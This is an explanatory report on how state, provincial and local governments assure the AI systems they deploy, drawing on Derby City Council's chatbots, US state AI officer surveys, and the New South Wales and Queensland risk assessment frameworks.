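# How state and local governments assure the AI systems they deploy

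## What does it take to assure an AI system in a state or local government?

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence that an AI system works acceptably and complies with law and policy, before and after launch. State, provincial and local governments need it because they now use AI to answer residents' questions, summarise meetings and draft case notes, and they usually buy the system from a vendor that knows far more about it than they do. Derby City Council, which runs local services for about 260,000 people in the English Midlands, is a fair example. In 2023 the council and Derby Homes, the company that manages its housing, launched Ali, a chatbot that answers tenants' housing questions on the web and by phone. The vendor, ICS.AI, also supplied Darcie, a chatbot for general council business.

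Derby City Council reported in spring 2026, in *Council's digital helpers mark three years of success*, that its chatbots Darcie and Ali had handled more than 3.2 million enquiries. Ali dealt with 44% of its cases without staff input, and 77% of the residents who left feedback on Darcie's web version were positive. The council gave no figure for how often either chatbot was right. A tenant who asks Ali about an eviction notice mostly needs a correct answer, and volume and satisfaction figures are poor evidence of correctness.

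The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks and effects, and communicating the findings to people who must decide whether to trust it. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), written jointly with the states and territories, adds that a government should understand the benefits it expects and be able to show that its use of AI is lawful. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* notes that organisations within the UK use the same terms to mean different things, and that usage also differs between countries.

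Most frameworks assess a use case, meaning one AI system applied to one task in one agency. Ali answering tenants is one use case, and the same software reviewing care packages would be another, with different people at risk.

### The steps, and the skill each one needs

Assurance starts with an AI register, which lists the systems that a government uses or plans to use, ideally with the purpose, vendor and responsible official for each. A register is thin evidence, but a government can't assess a system it doesn't know it has. Compiling one takes little technical skill, but it does require access to every department and a rule for what counts as AI that a non-specialist can apply. For example, the Australian Government framework suggests starting the assurance process if the project team identifies AI in a product, the vendor describes it as AI, or users or the public believe it is. Registers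 are recent in many places. Derbyshire County Council, a separate authority from Derby's, first added references to a register and an AI risk assessment to its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) in the seventh version, in March 2026.

A risk assessment uses a structured set of questions to assign a use case a risk level and set the controls it needs. It produces a written judgement of who could be harmed and how badly. Knowledge of the service and the law matters at least as much as knowledge of computing. Contributors to Derby City Council's equality impact assessment, *EIA transforming the council using AI technology*, included a head of safeguarding from adult social care, a head of projects and change, and a digital development manager. The weakness of risk assessments is that project teams often assess their own projects, and do so before anyone has seen the system perform.

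Testing replaces some of that opinion with numbers. Staff put realistic questions to the system and record how many answers are right, wrong or dangerous. Someone has to write the questions, someone who knows housing rules has to mark the answers, and someone has to know how many questions a reliable result needs. The National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025), advice for US officials, recommends setting the evaluation criteria and a baseline before deployment. The baseline is easy to skip, but a council that hasn't measured how often its call-centre staff make mistakes can't tell whether a chatbot that gets one answer in twenty wrong is an improvement.

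The contract determines how much of this evidence the government can get. The Australian framework suggests contract terms for clear accountabilities, access to relevant information and proof of performance testing throughout the system's life. Under the framework, buyers should also consider whether the vendor could support a review after an incident. Drafting such terms takes a procurement lawyer and a colleague technical enough to know what to ask for.

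Derby used its contract to manage risk. Haynes (2023), in *Transforming the Council using AI Technology*, asked the council's cabinet to approve a £7 million fixed-price contract, with payments phased according to outcomes and a second phase that would start only once the first had delivered. These terms gave the council leverage over the vendor, but it selected its AI projects by five kinds of financial gain: time saved, costs reduced, costs avoided, debts collected and revenue raised. The vendor ran the workshops and compiled the business cases, with council staff contributing. If the payment outcomes followed the same criteria, the vendor would lose money over a wrong answer to a tenant only if that answer also cost the council money.

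Human review is a rule that a person checks an AI system's output before anyone uses it or acts on it. It produces a record of corrections if the agency keeps one. Reviewers need to be able to do the task unaided and have time to disagree with the output. Haynes promised that Derby's AI systems would always have a "human-in-the-loop". The promise makes sense for a tool that drafts care assessments, since a social worker can read the draft first. It is hard to reconcile with Ali, whose 44% figure counts the cases that no member of staff handled. Tenants can ask for a human adviser during office hours, but a tenant who gets a convincing wrong answer has no reason to. For a chatbot, the nearest substitute is having staff read a sample of conversations afterwards.

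That sampling is part of monitoring, which means collecting evidence once a system is live about its accuracy in real conversations, complaints, and shifts over time. Monitoring needs someone who can analyse data, someone who knows the service and, above all, a sensible measure. Derby's experience shows how a poor measure can mislead. In December 2023 a council director announced a 42% "deflection rate" for phone calls, which counted both callers whose enquiry the AI had fulfilled and callers it had sent to another channel. Derby News' *Council's Darcie/Ali digital talker deflects 42% of callers with questionable answers* (2024) objected that the number does not separate callers who got an answer from those who hung up, and reported several misleading or incorrect answers. Derby News is a small local site and was looking at the older, non-generative version, but its objection to the measure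 is sound and applies equally to the 56% deflection rate that Government Technology's *Leading the AI revolution in local government* gave for the newer Darcie.

The last element is independent audit, an examination by a body that did not build, sell or run the system. Derby has an AI Compliance and Ethics Board, which Government Technology describes as "independently chaired". The chair is the council's Director of Corporate Governance, Procurement and Property, so the board is an internal control, though it may do useful work. An outside body, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), did audit Derby's handling of data. In *Derby City Council* (2024), the ICO told the council to ensure that all high-risk processing of personal data has a data protection impact assessment. The audit covered data protection in general, so it gives no evidence on whether the chatbots' answers are right.

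A council that wanted a full audit might struggle to buy a good one. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), auditors are likely to need knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards, and assurance firms report having trouble finding people with all four. The quality of the firms' services is unclear, and the companies being audited may withhold information on commercial grounds.

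### Why generative AI is harder to check than ordinary software

Testers of ordinary software enter an input, compare the output with the expected one, and repeat the same checks after each release. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt, disrupts nearly every part of this routine.

The same prompt can produce different answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports experiments that repeated identical prompts at temperature zero, the setting that should make output most consistent. The model gpt-4o-mini still gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and a small Llama model did so in about 9%. Altering the prompts raised the shares to 57% and 27%. These are small, older models, and much of the variation may be harmless rewording, since gpt-4o-mini's repeated answers shared most of their vocabulary. Even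 so, one correct answer in a test is weak evidence of what the next tenant will be told, especially since tenants phrase their questions differently.

Errors are also hard to spot, because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built 22,066 questions and answers from UK government web pages and used them to score 11 language models on factual accuracy. Performance varied widely, and the models gave long answers and seldom declined to answer. Majithia and colleagues warn that the harm from a wrong answer is "likely invisible" to the person who trusted it, which makes complaints an unreliable way to monitor for errors. The scores don't indicate Derby's error rate, because the benchmark tested what models recall unaided, whereas a council chatbot usually draws on the council's own pages.

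It is also hard to define a correct answer. A tenant who asks how to challenge a rent increase could get a dozen acceptable answers that differ in length, order and tone, and an answer in which every sentence is true may still leave out the deadline. Judging thousands of answers by hand is slow. Majithia and colleagues used a language model to write the questions and reference answers, and also used one as the judge. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs twice. This approach saves a lot of labour but requires trusting the judge. The reference answers also go out of date as policy changes, as will a council's own test set whenever its housing rules change.

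Finally, the system that a government tested may not be the one it is running a year later. In May 2025 Darcie moved to generative AI and began taking questions about adult social care. Any evidence that Derby had gathered on the old Darcie was now about a different system, and in spring 2026 the council was planning a similar upgrade for Ali. Derby at least knew about that change. Many vendors rent the underlying language model from a larger company, and either firm can replace or adjust it without the customer noticing. The Australian Government's *Evaluate*, part of a standard for federal agencies, warns that small changes can have large effects on an AI system and so call for more thorough retesting. It adds that a system which learns while in use changes its behaviour without a formal update. A contractual duty to give notice of changes is therefore valuable because it tells a council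 when to retest.

CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from the UK government's central digital office, concludes that showing a system works once is not enough. It distinguishes testing, which covers the whole system with its interfaces and connections, from evaluation, which covers the AI model inside it. A council that buys a chatbot can do a fair amount of the testing itself, but it will often have to rely on the vendor to evaluate the model.

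### How state and local governments differ from national ones, and from each other

National governments face the same difficulties but have more staff to deal with them. Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, observes that US states are taking on AI laws and their implementation without the expertise typically found in federal agencies. The Australian federal standard assumes that an agency can already test ordinary software, an assumption that would not hold for many councils.

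The services differ as well. Local Digital's *Use AI to improve local services*, from a UK programme that supports councils, lists homelessness, social care for adults and children, and special educational needs among the services under most pressure. People who use these services are often in crisis and find it hard to notice or contest a mistake.

Small buyers also have little influence over large vendors. Haynes told Derby's cabinet that few alternatives were on the market. The council relies on ICS.AI and on Microsoft's cloud. Derby City Council's *Artificial Intelligence*, the privacy notice for its AI work, says that its purposes for processing residents' information, and the parties it shares that information with, "may not be known yet or may change". Some buyers fall back on judgement. The Local Government Association's *South Cambridgeshire* praises a district council for its due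 diligence and for "trusting their instincts" in choosing a chatbot, which was running within two months of signature. Those instincts may have been good, but another council could not use them as evidence.

The three countries in this comparison divide power differently. Australia has six states and two self-governing mainland territories, each with its own parliament. The states run hospitals, schools, police and public housing. The largest, New South Wales, has more than eight million people. The national framework leaves each government to write its own detailed rules. Local councils exist under state law and do much less.

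US states range from under 600,000 people in Wyoming to about 39 million in California. Their legislatures can pass AI laws that bind private companies as well as state agencies. By 2025, at least 30 states had issued guidance on AI use in their agencies, according to the National Academies. Cities and counties get their powers from the states. Some, such as New York City, have more people than most states, while many small towns have a few staff.

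The UK has more than 300 councils in England and 65 across Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. England has no state tier, so its councils take their powers and duties directly from Parliament. Some areas split the work between a county and several districts, while others, including Derby, have a single unitary authority that does all of it. A council can set internal policy and choose what to buy, but it cannot pass an AI law. It also often has duties, especially social care, that in Australia fall to the states or the federal government.

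### Having a policy and having the capacity to carry it out

A government can have a policy for every step of assurance without carrying out any of the steps. It has the capacity to carry out a step only when a particular person has the skill, time and authority to do it and act on the result.

A 2023 California law required the state's Department of Technology to compile a comprehensive inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, with a first report due by January 2025. According to Siegel Singh, the department polled agency officials in two emails and reported that no agency used any such system. Siegel Singh disputes this with a list of publicly disclosed systems. Some are weak counterexamples, such as a generative AI system for budget analysis that a finance department had planned but was not yet using. But the list also includes a Thomson Reuters algorithm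 that scores applicants to the state's employment agency on how likely their applications are to be fraudulent, which would count as "high-risk" under all but a very narrow reading of the term. Even with written guidance for their own inventories, many federal agencies at first failed to disclose every use.

Derby's difficulty is more closely tied to the reason for buying AI. Hello Rayo's *AI used to fill 100 vacant jobs* reports that the council's chief executive told a budget meeting in January 2026 that AI had taken 100 posts, all vacant at the time, out of the budget. Councils buy these systems largely to save staff time, including that of the staff who know enough about housing to check a chatbot's answers.

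## What staff, money and authority do these governments have for the work?

Nearly every US state now has someone in charge of AI, but many of these officials have too few staff, no budget of their own and limited power over other agencies. The main evidence is a 2026 survey of state AI officers by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), whose members run the states' central technology offices. According to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), at least 46 states have assigned someone to direct AI, and 25 have an official with AI in their job title. In 2023, fewer than one in five states had a chief AI officer or an equivalent.

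The survey covered 33 states and territories. Almost all respondents (97%) said their states had AI policies or guidance, and 83% had a process through which agencies submit proposed use cases for review. But three-quarters named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges, and 56% said their state had no dedicated AI budget. Many also have limited authority. Although 72% have a remit over every executive branch agency, only 44% can set statewide AI policies and standards on their own, and another 16% share that power with another body. Just over half can enforce the policies.

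The respondents know their own circumstances well, but they would benefit from the wider authority that NASCIO's report recommends giving them. At least 17 states did not take part, and they may have done less about AI than those that did. In NASCIO's separate 2026 survey of chief information officers, 78% reported having an AI governance framework, compared with the 97% with policies or guidance. Some of that gap is probably due to wording, since guidance alone isn't a framework, but states with an AI officer available to answer a survey are also more likely to have a policy.

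A bigger limitation is that these figures count policies and processes. An officer working alone and one with a team of ten could both report insufficient staffing, and a state could have a review process even if no one there had ever asked a chatbot a test question.

### English councils

The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) gives the nearest equivalent for England. The association, which represents councils, invited heads of IT or other responsible officers at all 317 English councils to complete a survey between December 2024 and February 2025. The results cover 104 councils, or 33%. District councils had the lowest response rate, at 24%. About 30 of the 104 did not update the answers they had given in an earlier round in February and March 2024. The association warns against treating the results as representative.

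Almost all the respondents (95%) were using or exploring AI, but only 21% thought their workforce had the skills and knowledge for it. When asked to pick the biggest barriers to deploying AI, 62% chose lack of funding, 56% lack of staff capabilities and 52% lack of staff capacity. These answers are only indirect evidence about assurance, because a council would choose lack of funding whether it couldn't afford to buy the software or couldn't afford to check it.

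Of the 67 councils that were paying a vendor for AI or arranging to, 58% said that not knowing how to evaluate products was a barrier to a great or moderate extent, and 61% said the same about not understanding how AI is embedded in a product. A year earlier, 65% had reported difficulty evaluating products to that extent, but only 40 councils answered then, so the improvement may not be real.

Governance of AI was limited. Some 41% of respondents had a specific AI policy, and 49% relied on existing policies, such as those on data protection. Only 13% managed AI risks with quality assurance processes, the listed option closest to testing, and 16% used none of the listed measures. Over the previous five years, more respondents had increased spending on AI applications (44%) than on staff or contractors (30%) or training (30%).

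More recent interviews suggest that the skills problem persists. *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026), a review for a research hub led by the University of Birmingham, drew on interviews with 35 people from councils, central government and other organisations. It found that specialist staff were few, unevenly spread across councils and increasingly stretched as demand for AI grew.

The wider finances help explain this. English councils' core funding per person fell by 18% in real terms between 2010/11 and 2024/25, although it has been rising again since 2021/22. The fall was 26% in the most deprived tenth of areas, where residents depend most on housing and social care, and 11% in the least deprived tenth. Fenning also reports that full-time-equivalent employment in local government fell from 1.6 million in 2009 to 900,000 in 2025, though these two figures come from different publications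 and may not count the same groups of staff.

### Size, readiness and the measurement of results

Large authorities are not consistently ahead of small ones, which suggests that money and staff are not the only factors. *AI Readiness of UK Local Authorities 2025* (Blaha, Shorr and colleagues, 2025) scored 208 councils, 56% of the UK total, from 1 to 5 on each of their data, their use of AI and their culture around it. The Heriot-Watt University team worked mostly from public documents such as minutes, policies, case studies and social media posts, because only 26 councils were represented in its questionnaire.

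Population correlated strongly with the scores. In England, more than 80% of non-metropolitan districts scored below 3 for their use of AI, while 60% of county councils scored 3 or more. But there were many exceptions. Blaha and colleagues compared each council's score with the one predicted from its population and number of elected seats. Orkney Islands Council, one of the smallest in the UK, scored higher than predicted, while Ashford and Test Valley, two mid-sized English districts, scored lower. The researchers attribute these differences to leadership, governance and a clear digital strategy. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because it only accounts for council size.

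The scores are also a poor measure of assurance. The top mark for AI use goes to councils that have deployed AI across several business units, so a council that tested its only chatbot, found it unreliable and withdrew it could score lower than one that launched the same product without checking it. The study also partly measures how much councils publish, because the researchers chose councils that had published enough to assess and treated the scarcity of public information in Wales as a sign of low maturity.

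Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) bears more directly on whether governments check results. The non-profit, which works on digital public services, used public documents to rate all 50 US states and Washington, D.C. on four stages of adopting AI, and gave the states a chance to correct the drafts. The table shows the number of jurisdictions at each level.

| Stage | Early | Developing | Established | Advanced |
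|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness: leadership, staff skills and infrastructure | 8 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Piloting: controlled trials | 10 | 18 | 19 | 4 |
| Implementation: AI in routine operations | 26 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Impact: measuring results and learning from them | 29 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

The seven states rated Established for impact are Maryland, New Jersey, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas, Utah and Vermont. Some well-prepared states were weaker at measuring impact. Of the 11 states rated Advanced for readiness, five (Colorado, Georgia, Minnesota, New York and Washington) were only Developing for impact. The gap was wider in Ohio, which was rated Advanced for piloting, Established for implementation and Early for impact.

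This is partly because states evaluate trials more carefully than live systems. Code for America praised the pilot evaluations from Colorado and Pennsylvania but found that regular statewide reporting on performance was rare. States also published little about how they watch for declining performance or respond to incidents. A state that does this work without publishing it would get a lower rating than it deserves, but residents and other governments could not know the work was being done.

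Even an Established rating is weak evidence that a state's AI gives correct answers. The criteria include accuracy and error rates, but states with this rating frequently report figures on cost savings, recovered fraud, staff hours saved and service improvements. An agency can do well on most of these measures while its chatbot gives people wrong information, as with Derby's payment terms.

These surveys and ratings cover only the US and the UK. They are a poor guide to staffing in Australian states, which run many more services than English councils do and, unlike US states, have agreed on a common assurance framework with their national government.

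### Why the shortage persists

States can create an AI officer post more quickly than they can fund a team. State chief information officers set up most of these posts by directive, whereas new money for staff usually needs a vote in the legislature. Govern For America's *AI x Talent* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 50 people in government, non-profits and universities, including AI leads from 13 states. It found that few states had hired anyone for an AI-specific role. The leading states were only starting to submit budget requests for bigger AI teams, and many chief information officers expected to wait several budget cycles for the posts. NASCIO's finding that 56% of respondents still had no dedicated budget in late 2026 fits that forecast.

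The teams states are asking for may not include a tester either. Govern For America recommends a central unit with an AI director, a policy manager responsible for safe use and a product manager responsible for productive use. Maryland already had a chief AI officer with two supporting posts of this kind. Someone in one of these three posts could learn to run tests, but testing isn't the main job of any of them.

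The way central technology offices get their money makes this harder. In NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), chief information officers said their challenges included lack of funding and the difficulty of innovating under "chargeback", an arrangement in which the central office bills other agencies for its services. An agency has less reason to pay the central office to look for faults in a chatbot than to pay for the chatbot itself.

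English councils have a similar problem. Fenning found that they struggled to make a case for investing in AI to save money unless they planned to cut staff, and that the lack of firm evidence on results made any investment harder to justify. A council with nobody to evaluate its AI can't produce that evidence, so it may also struggle to justify hiring an evaluator.

Code for America found that states often add AI governance to existing technology roles, partly because they lack resources. NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026) reports that 31 states have a chief privacy officer or equivalent, and that many of these officers play a central part in AI governance. It also reports that most of them lack dedicated funding, clear authority and enough staff. Taylor Bothke, who is both Idaho's chief privacy officer and its accessibility manager, told StateTech (2026), "I am a team of one, and I have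 no funding."

Other technology officials are under similar pressure. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* describes state security chiefs dealing with worse threats and the spread of AI on tightening budgets. In NASCIO and the Beeck Center's *The 2025 State Chief Data Officer Survey*, which covered 27 states, one data officer reported spending most of their time making the case for data management and securing funding. Combining roles can make sense in a small government, since a privacy officer already reads vendor contracts and knows where the sensitive data is. But checking a chatbot then competes with more urgent work, such as responding to a data breach.

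Pay is the most familiar explanation for the shortage, because technology companies want many of the same people and can usually offer them more. It is hard to tell how much of the shortage pay explains. The Local Government Association's survey did not include pay in its list of barriers, so it doesn't show whether councils advertised posts and failed to fill them or never had posts to advertise. Blaha and colleagues do list inaccessible talent markets, alongside funding, among the constraints on smaller English districts.

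Govern For America argues that US states have more than enough young, technically minded people who want to work for them, and that the real problem is matching these people to jobs. The organisation has an interest in this diagnosis because it places graduates in state and local government through two-year fellowships. Microsoft also helped fund the research, although Govern For America kept editorial control. The claim may well be right for junior posts, since a capable graduate could assemble test questions and count the errors. But Govern For America also acknowledges that the core AI roles need people with experience of large organisations, and few graduates would be confident enough to tell the head of a benefits agency that its new system isn't ready.

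States can sometimes fill senior posts from industry, despite competition from companies. Illinois created the post of chief AI officer in 2025 as its main executive and policy authority on AI. GovTech's *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* (2026) reported in June that Kader Sakkaria would be the first to hold it. This one appointment is little evidence of whether Illinois could also hire the five or ten specialists who might work under him.

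### Would more staff solve the problem?

More staff would help only if someone can act on what they find. If a reviewer discovers that a chatbot gives wrong advice about benefits but the agency is free to launch it anyway, a second reviewer will mostly add detail to a report that the agency can ignore. This seems to be a real risk, since 83% of NASCIO's respondents reported a process for reviewing proposed uses but only just over half could enforce AI policies.

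That comparison probably overstates the problem. The survey figures describe only the AI officer's own powers, and an officer who can't enforce a policy may report to a chief information officer who can. But the officer still has to persuade that superior each time an agency resists, and the superior may also be responsible for getting AI into use quickly.

NASCIO argues in its report that giving AI officers full authority would reduce the burden on agencies and staff. This makes sense, because one binding standard would save an officer from negotiating separately with dozens of agencies. In a passage of its privacy report quoted by StateScoop (2026), NASCIO similarly says that privacy programmes mature quickly where officers have "authority, executive support and resources". But if the successful programmes have all three, their success can't show what authority would achieve without resources.

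Evidence from Code for America, however, gives some reason to doubt that authority would be enough by itself. Of the aspects of readiness it examined, infrastructure, which includes data systems and computing, was the strongest predictor of performance at later stages, especially of measuring impact. Building staff skills was also very important, but leadership and governance did not stand out in the same way. This is a correlation across 51 jurisdictions, and Code for America rated both readiness and later performance itself, using public documents. Wealthy states may also have more of everything.

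California's inventory of high-risk systems is empty, but not because the department that compiled it lacked a mandate. The department had a legal duty to compile the inventory, which is firmer backing than most AI officers have.

In an English council, authority depends largely on who can overrule whom within the council. Few respondents to the Local Government Association survey saw lack of support from senior managers (13%) or politicians (4%) as a major barrier to deploying AI. But a chief executive who is keen to deploy AI may be much less willing to delay a launch, particularly if the budget already counts the savings. Only 38% of respondents managed AI risk through a senior responsible owner, a named official who answers for it. In the others, it may be unclear who could stop a launch.

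Giving AI officials more authority costs less than hiring staff. The chief information officers who created AI posts by directive have the power to issue another directive, without waiting for a budget cycle, that lets those officials delay a launch until they have seen test results. This authority would be much less useful in a one-person office like Idaho's privacy programme, where nobody has time to run the tests and the official would still have to rely on the vendor's claims.

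## How do Australian states decide which AI uses need close scrutiny?

Staff who can examine an AI system properly are scarce, so a government needs a low-effort way to decide which systems they should examine. New South Wales uses its AI Assessment Framework, a scored questionnaire for state agencies. The state launched the current version in January 2026 (Pollock, *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*, 2026).

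The previous version was the same long assessment for every system and could take more than 40 hours. Daniel Ward, an adviser in the state's Office for AI, told Digital NSW, the central digital agency, that it also needed a lot of specialist input and left agencies to judge their own level of risk. Teams could interpret the questions differently. For example, the NSW Government's *NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024) required teams to say whether failure or misuse of their system could harm anyone. A cautious team could answer yes for almost any software, while an optimistic team could answer no for a system that screens welfare claims.

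### From 16 questions to a risk level

Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), a web page since updated, describes the new framework as an Excel workbook in four parts. The project team first records what the system does, who is responsible for it and whether the right experts are involved. It then answers 16 questions, which Ward estimates takes about 15 minutes. The answers determine a risk level and a list of mandatory follow-up work, such as a privacy impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment or a cyber security review. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, a case study for public servants, notes that an agency using the workbook cannot choose what is on this list.

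The third part, the "deep dive", has more questions, which link particular risks to suggested controls. Ward describes it as a toolkit for higher-risk uses, but it is optional according to the web page, so a team with a high-risk system could apparently skip it. In the last part, the agency records its sign-off and files the workbook. If the rating is high or critical, the agency must also enter the use case in its AI register and refer it to the state's AI Review Committee.

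CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped design and test the scoring. Its paper *Building trust in government AI* describes ten dimensions of risk. Three would be present even if a human official did the task: the task's purpose and domain, whether harm could be irreversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The other seven depend on how a government agency designs and runs the system, including how much the system does without human involvement and how sensitive its data is.

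The scoring combines rules with a points total. Some rules rate a use as high risk by default if it involves health, safety or fundamental rights, or if harm could be irreversible. Others catch dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a system whose mistakes people cannot get corrected. A further set catches high risks that those rules missed. The workbook then compares the total score with the rules' results, and a mismatch indicates an unusual case. This is better than a simple total, in which several reassuring answers could cancel out an alarming one. CSIRO also mentions 32 critical uses that the designers defined in advance, such as health diagnosis.

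The rating is meant to show inherent risk, the risk before safeguards. This is a bigger change than the time saved. The NSW Department of Customer Service told the state parliament in *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) that an agency had to go to the committee if its risk was still mid-range or higher after mitigation. An agency could therefore avoid review by giving itself credit for safeguards it had only planned. This is now harder but still possible to some extent, because the seven design dimensions include human override and ways to correct errors, so a team can improve its score by promising more human review than it will deliver.

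### A meeting summariser and an eligibility chatbot

The table compares two invented cases on CSIRO's ten dimensions. In the first, a policy team uses a vendor's tool to draft minutes of its internal meetings, and a staff member corrects each draft. In the second, a chatbot on an agency's website tells people whose homes have flooded whether they qualify for an emergency grant.

| Dimension | Meeting summariser | Eligibility chatbot |
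|---|---|---|
| Purpose and domain | Office administration | Access to emergency money |
| Irreversibility of harm | Staff can correct the minutes later | A family told it is ineligible may miss the deadline |
| Affected people | Staff who were at the meeting | People who have just lost their homes |
| Autonomy and human override | Someone edits every draft | Nobody reads the answer first |
| Data sensitivity | Internal discussion and staff names | Addresses, income and perhaps health |
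| Redress and correction | Colleagues can object | The resident may never learn of the error |
| Lifecycle maturity | Established product | New service |
| Control and transparency | The vendor controls the model | The vendor controls the model |
| Security and operating context | Internal network | Open to anyone online |
| Directness of decisions | No decision about a resident | Affects whether a resident applies |

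Both cases depend on a vendor but otherwise differ. The summariser would probably be low risk, and the team could start using it after meeting the standard legal and policy requirements. The chatbot would be high risk. The NSW Government uses almost the same example in *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*. It classes a public chatbot that helps people apply for services as high risk because the chatbot could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. The rating triggers safeguards such as a privacy impact assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and accessibility requirements. The agency must also submit the chatbot to the AI Review Committee.

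The summariser's low rating applies only to the use the team described. Suppose a colleague in child protection starts using the same tool to record case conferences. The notes now contain sensitive facts about a vulnerable child, and a court or a social worker may later rely on them. Agencies have to repeat the assessment when features, datasets, purposes or decision contexts change, so this use needs a new assessment. But the colleague has not bought anything or started a project, so they may not realise this.

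### What happens to a high-risk use

Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists 12 members, chaired by Ed Santow, a law professor and former Human Rights Commissioner. Most work outside government, in fields such as data science, privacy and cyber security. The members also include the head of Digital NSW and an assistant police commissioner. The committee advises the agency proposing the system, which keeps full authority to decide. Members start from an assessment completed by that agency, so the description they first see is written by the people who want to launch the system.

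Even so, the committee's advice seems to have had some effect. Brookes, in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*, reported that the committee passed a dozen projects in its first year and that all of them needed changes, though it isn't clear how large the changes were. The committee's workload could grow, because many agencies will want a chatbot that helps people apply for services, and under the new framework each one should go to the committee. If referrals rose to a hundred a year, its part-time experts would have to spend much less time on each.

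The NSW AI Operational Policy, issued in July 2026, makes the framework part of a broader set of duties. Gliddon (2026) reports in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* that each agency must appoint an accountable official, set up AI governance and register every AI use case on a central platform. Registration determines whether a use case needs an assessment. Agencies must still refer high-risk and critical uses to the committee. The policy does not cover ordinary automation that follows fixed rules, such as spreadsheet macros.

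Registering every AI use could matter more than any single assessment. Under the workbook's rules, agencies had to register only high-risk and critical uses, so the central office had no easy way to notice a risky system that its owners had rated as low risk. With a full list, the office could pick some low-rated systems at random and check their assessments.

The policy does not bind local councils, universities or suppliers. Councils can copy the state's approach, but they then have to update their own policies when the state's rules change. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of Waverley Council, in eastern Sydney, describes the council as aligned with the state framework, but it uses the principles of the ethics policy that the Operational Policy replaced. Suppliers' duties to an agency still depend on their contracts.

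### The seatbelt cameras

Transport for NSW, the state transport agency, runs a camera programme that went through a high-risk review. Since July 2024 the state has used AI to detect drivers and passengers who are not wearing seatbelts properly. The system uses image recognition to classify photographs and does not generate text. According to the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026), it was among the first projects to go before the AI Review Committee.

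Transport for NSW did much of the work before launch. It commissioned Monash University researchers to model the benefits, and they estimated that the cameras would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years. The agency worked on privacy controls with its lawyers and the Privacy Commissioner and wrote privacy requirements into the vendor's contract. It also identified the legal changes needed early enough for parliament to pass them in 2023.

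The AI only filters images. It promptly deletes those that show no offence, and at least three people review each possible offence before a driver gets a fine. Drivers can ask for a review or go to court. Transport for NSW conducts regular audits and compares several sources of data to look for trends in complaints and the system's performance.

The human reviewers' rejections also give a measure of the AI's mistakes. In the first year the system flagged 85,328 possible seatbelt offences and the state issued 72,104 fines, according to *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines*, a NewsWire story. The reviewers therefore rejected about 15% of the detections, which is good evidence that their review is more than a formality. The rate doesn't show how many offences the AI missed or how many drivers were wrongly fined. Wrong fines can get through even with human review. WhichCar,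 a motoring site, reports that Western Australia withdrew more than 2,000 of about 53,000 infringements from a similar system.

The flood-grant chatbot would be hard to review in the same way. The cameras can scan over 100 million trips, but fewer than one in a thousand are flagged, so the state can assign three reviewers to each flagged case. The chatbot, like Derby's Ali, would send every answer straight to a resident, so its agency would have to rely on testing and on reviewing a sample of its conversations.

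### Queensland and the other states

Queensland's main tool is the Foundational AI Risk Assessment, or FAIRA. According to the Queensland Government, the state's AI governance policy binds all departments and, for some purposes, statutory bodies. It requires them to set up governance arrangements that take account of an international standard. For some time, agencies could choose their own risk assessment method. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment guideline* presented FAIRA "or equivalent" as a way to meet the policy, and following the guideline was optional.

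The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) records a commitment from the responsible department to mandate FAIRA, or a lighter version, by late 2026. The lighter version, FAIRA LITE, an optional tool for low-risk trials, appeared in August 2026 in the Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment* (2026). That document states that AI systems in deployed use must go through the full FAIRA.

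A team that wants to use it first answers ten questions with yes, no or maybe. If any answer is yes or maybe, the team should use the full FAIRA instead. The flood-grant chatbot would fail because it is public-facing. The meeting summariser might fail too, since one question is whether the output involves data regulated by law. Minutes of government meetings are public records and often contain personal information, so a careful official would have to answer "maybe". Queensland's list is easier to understand than the NSW scoring, and a team can't offset a bad answer with good ones. But it could send many harmless tools to a long assessment, which is the problem NSW was trying to fix.

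Queensland does better on testing because a team using FAIRA LITE has to explain how it will test, evaluate and monitor the system, with metrics, performance thresholds and realistic scenarios. The answer is free text and the form sets no pass mark, but a blank answer would at least show that the team had no plan. The guidance also lists a new model as a reason to update the assessment. NSW's list of reasons covers features, datasets, purposes and decision contexts, and a vendor could replace the language model behind a chatbot without obviously changing any of them.

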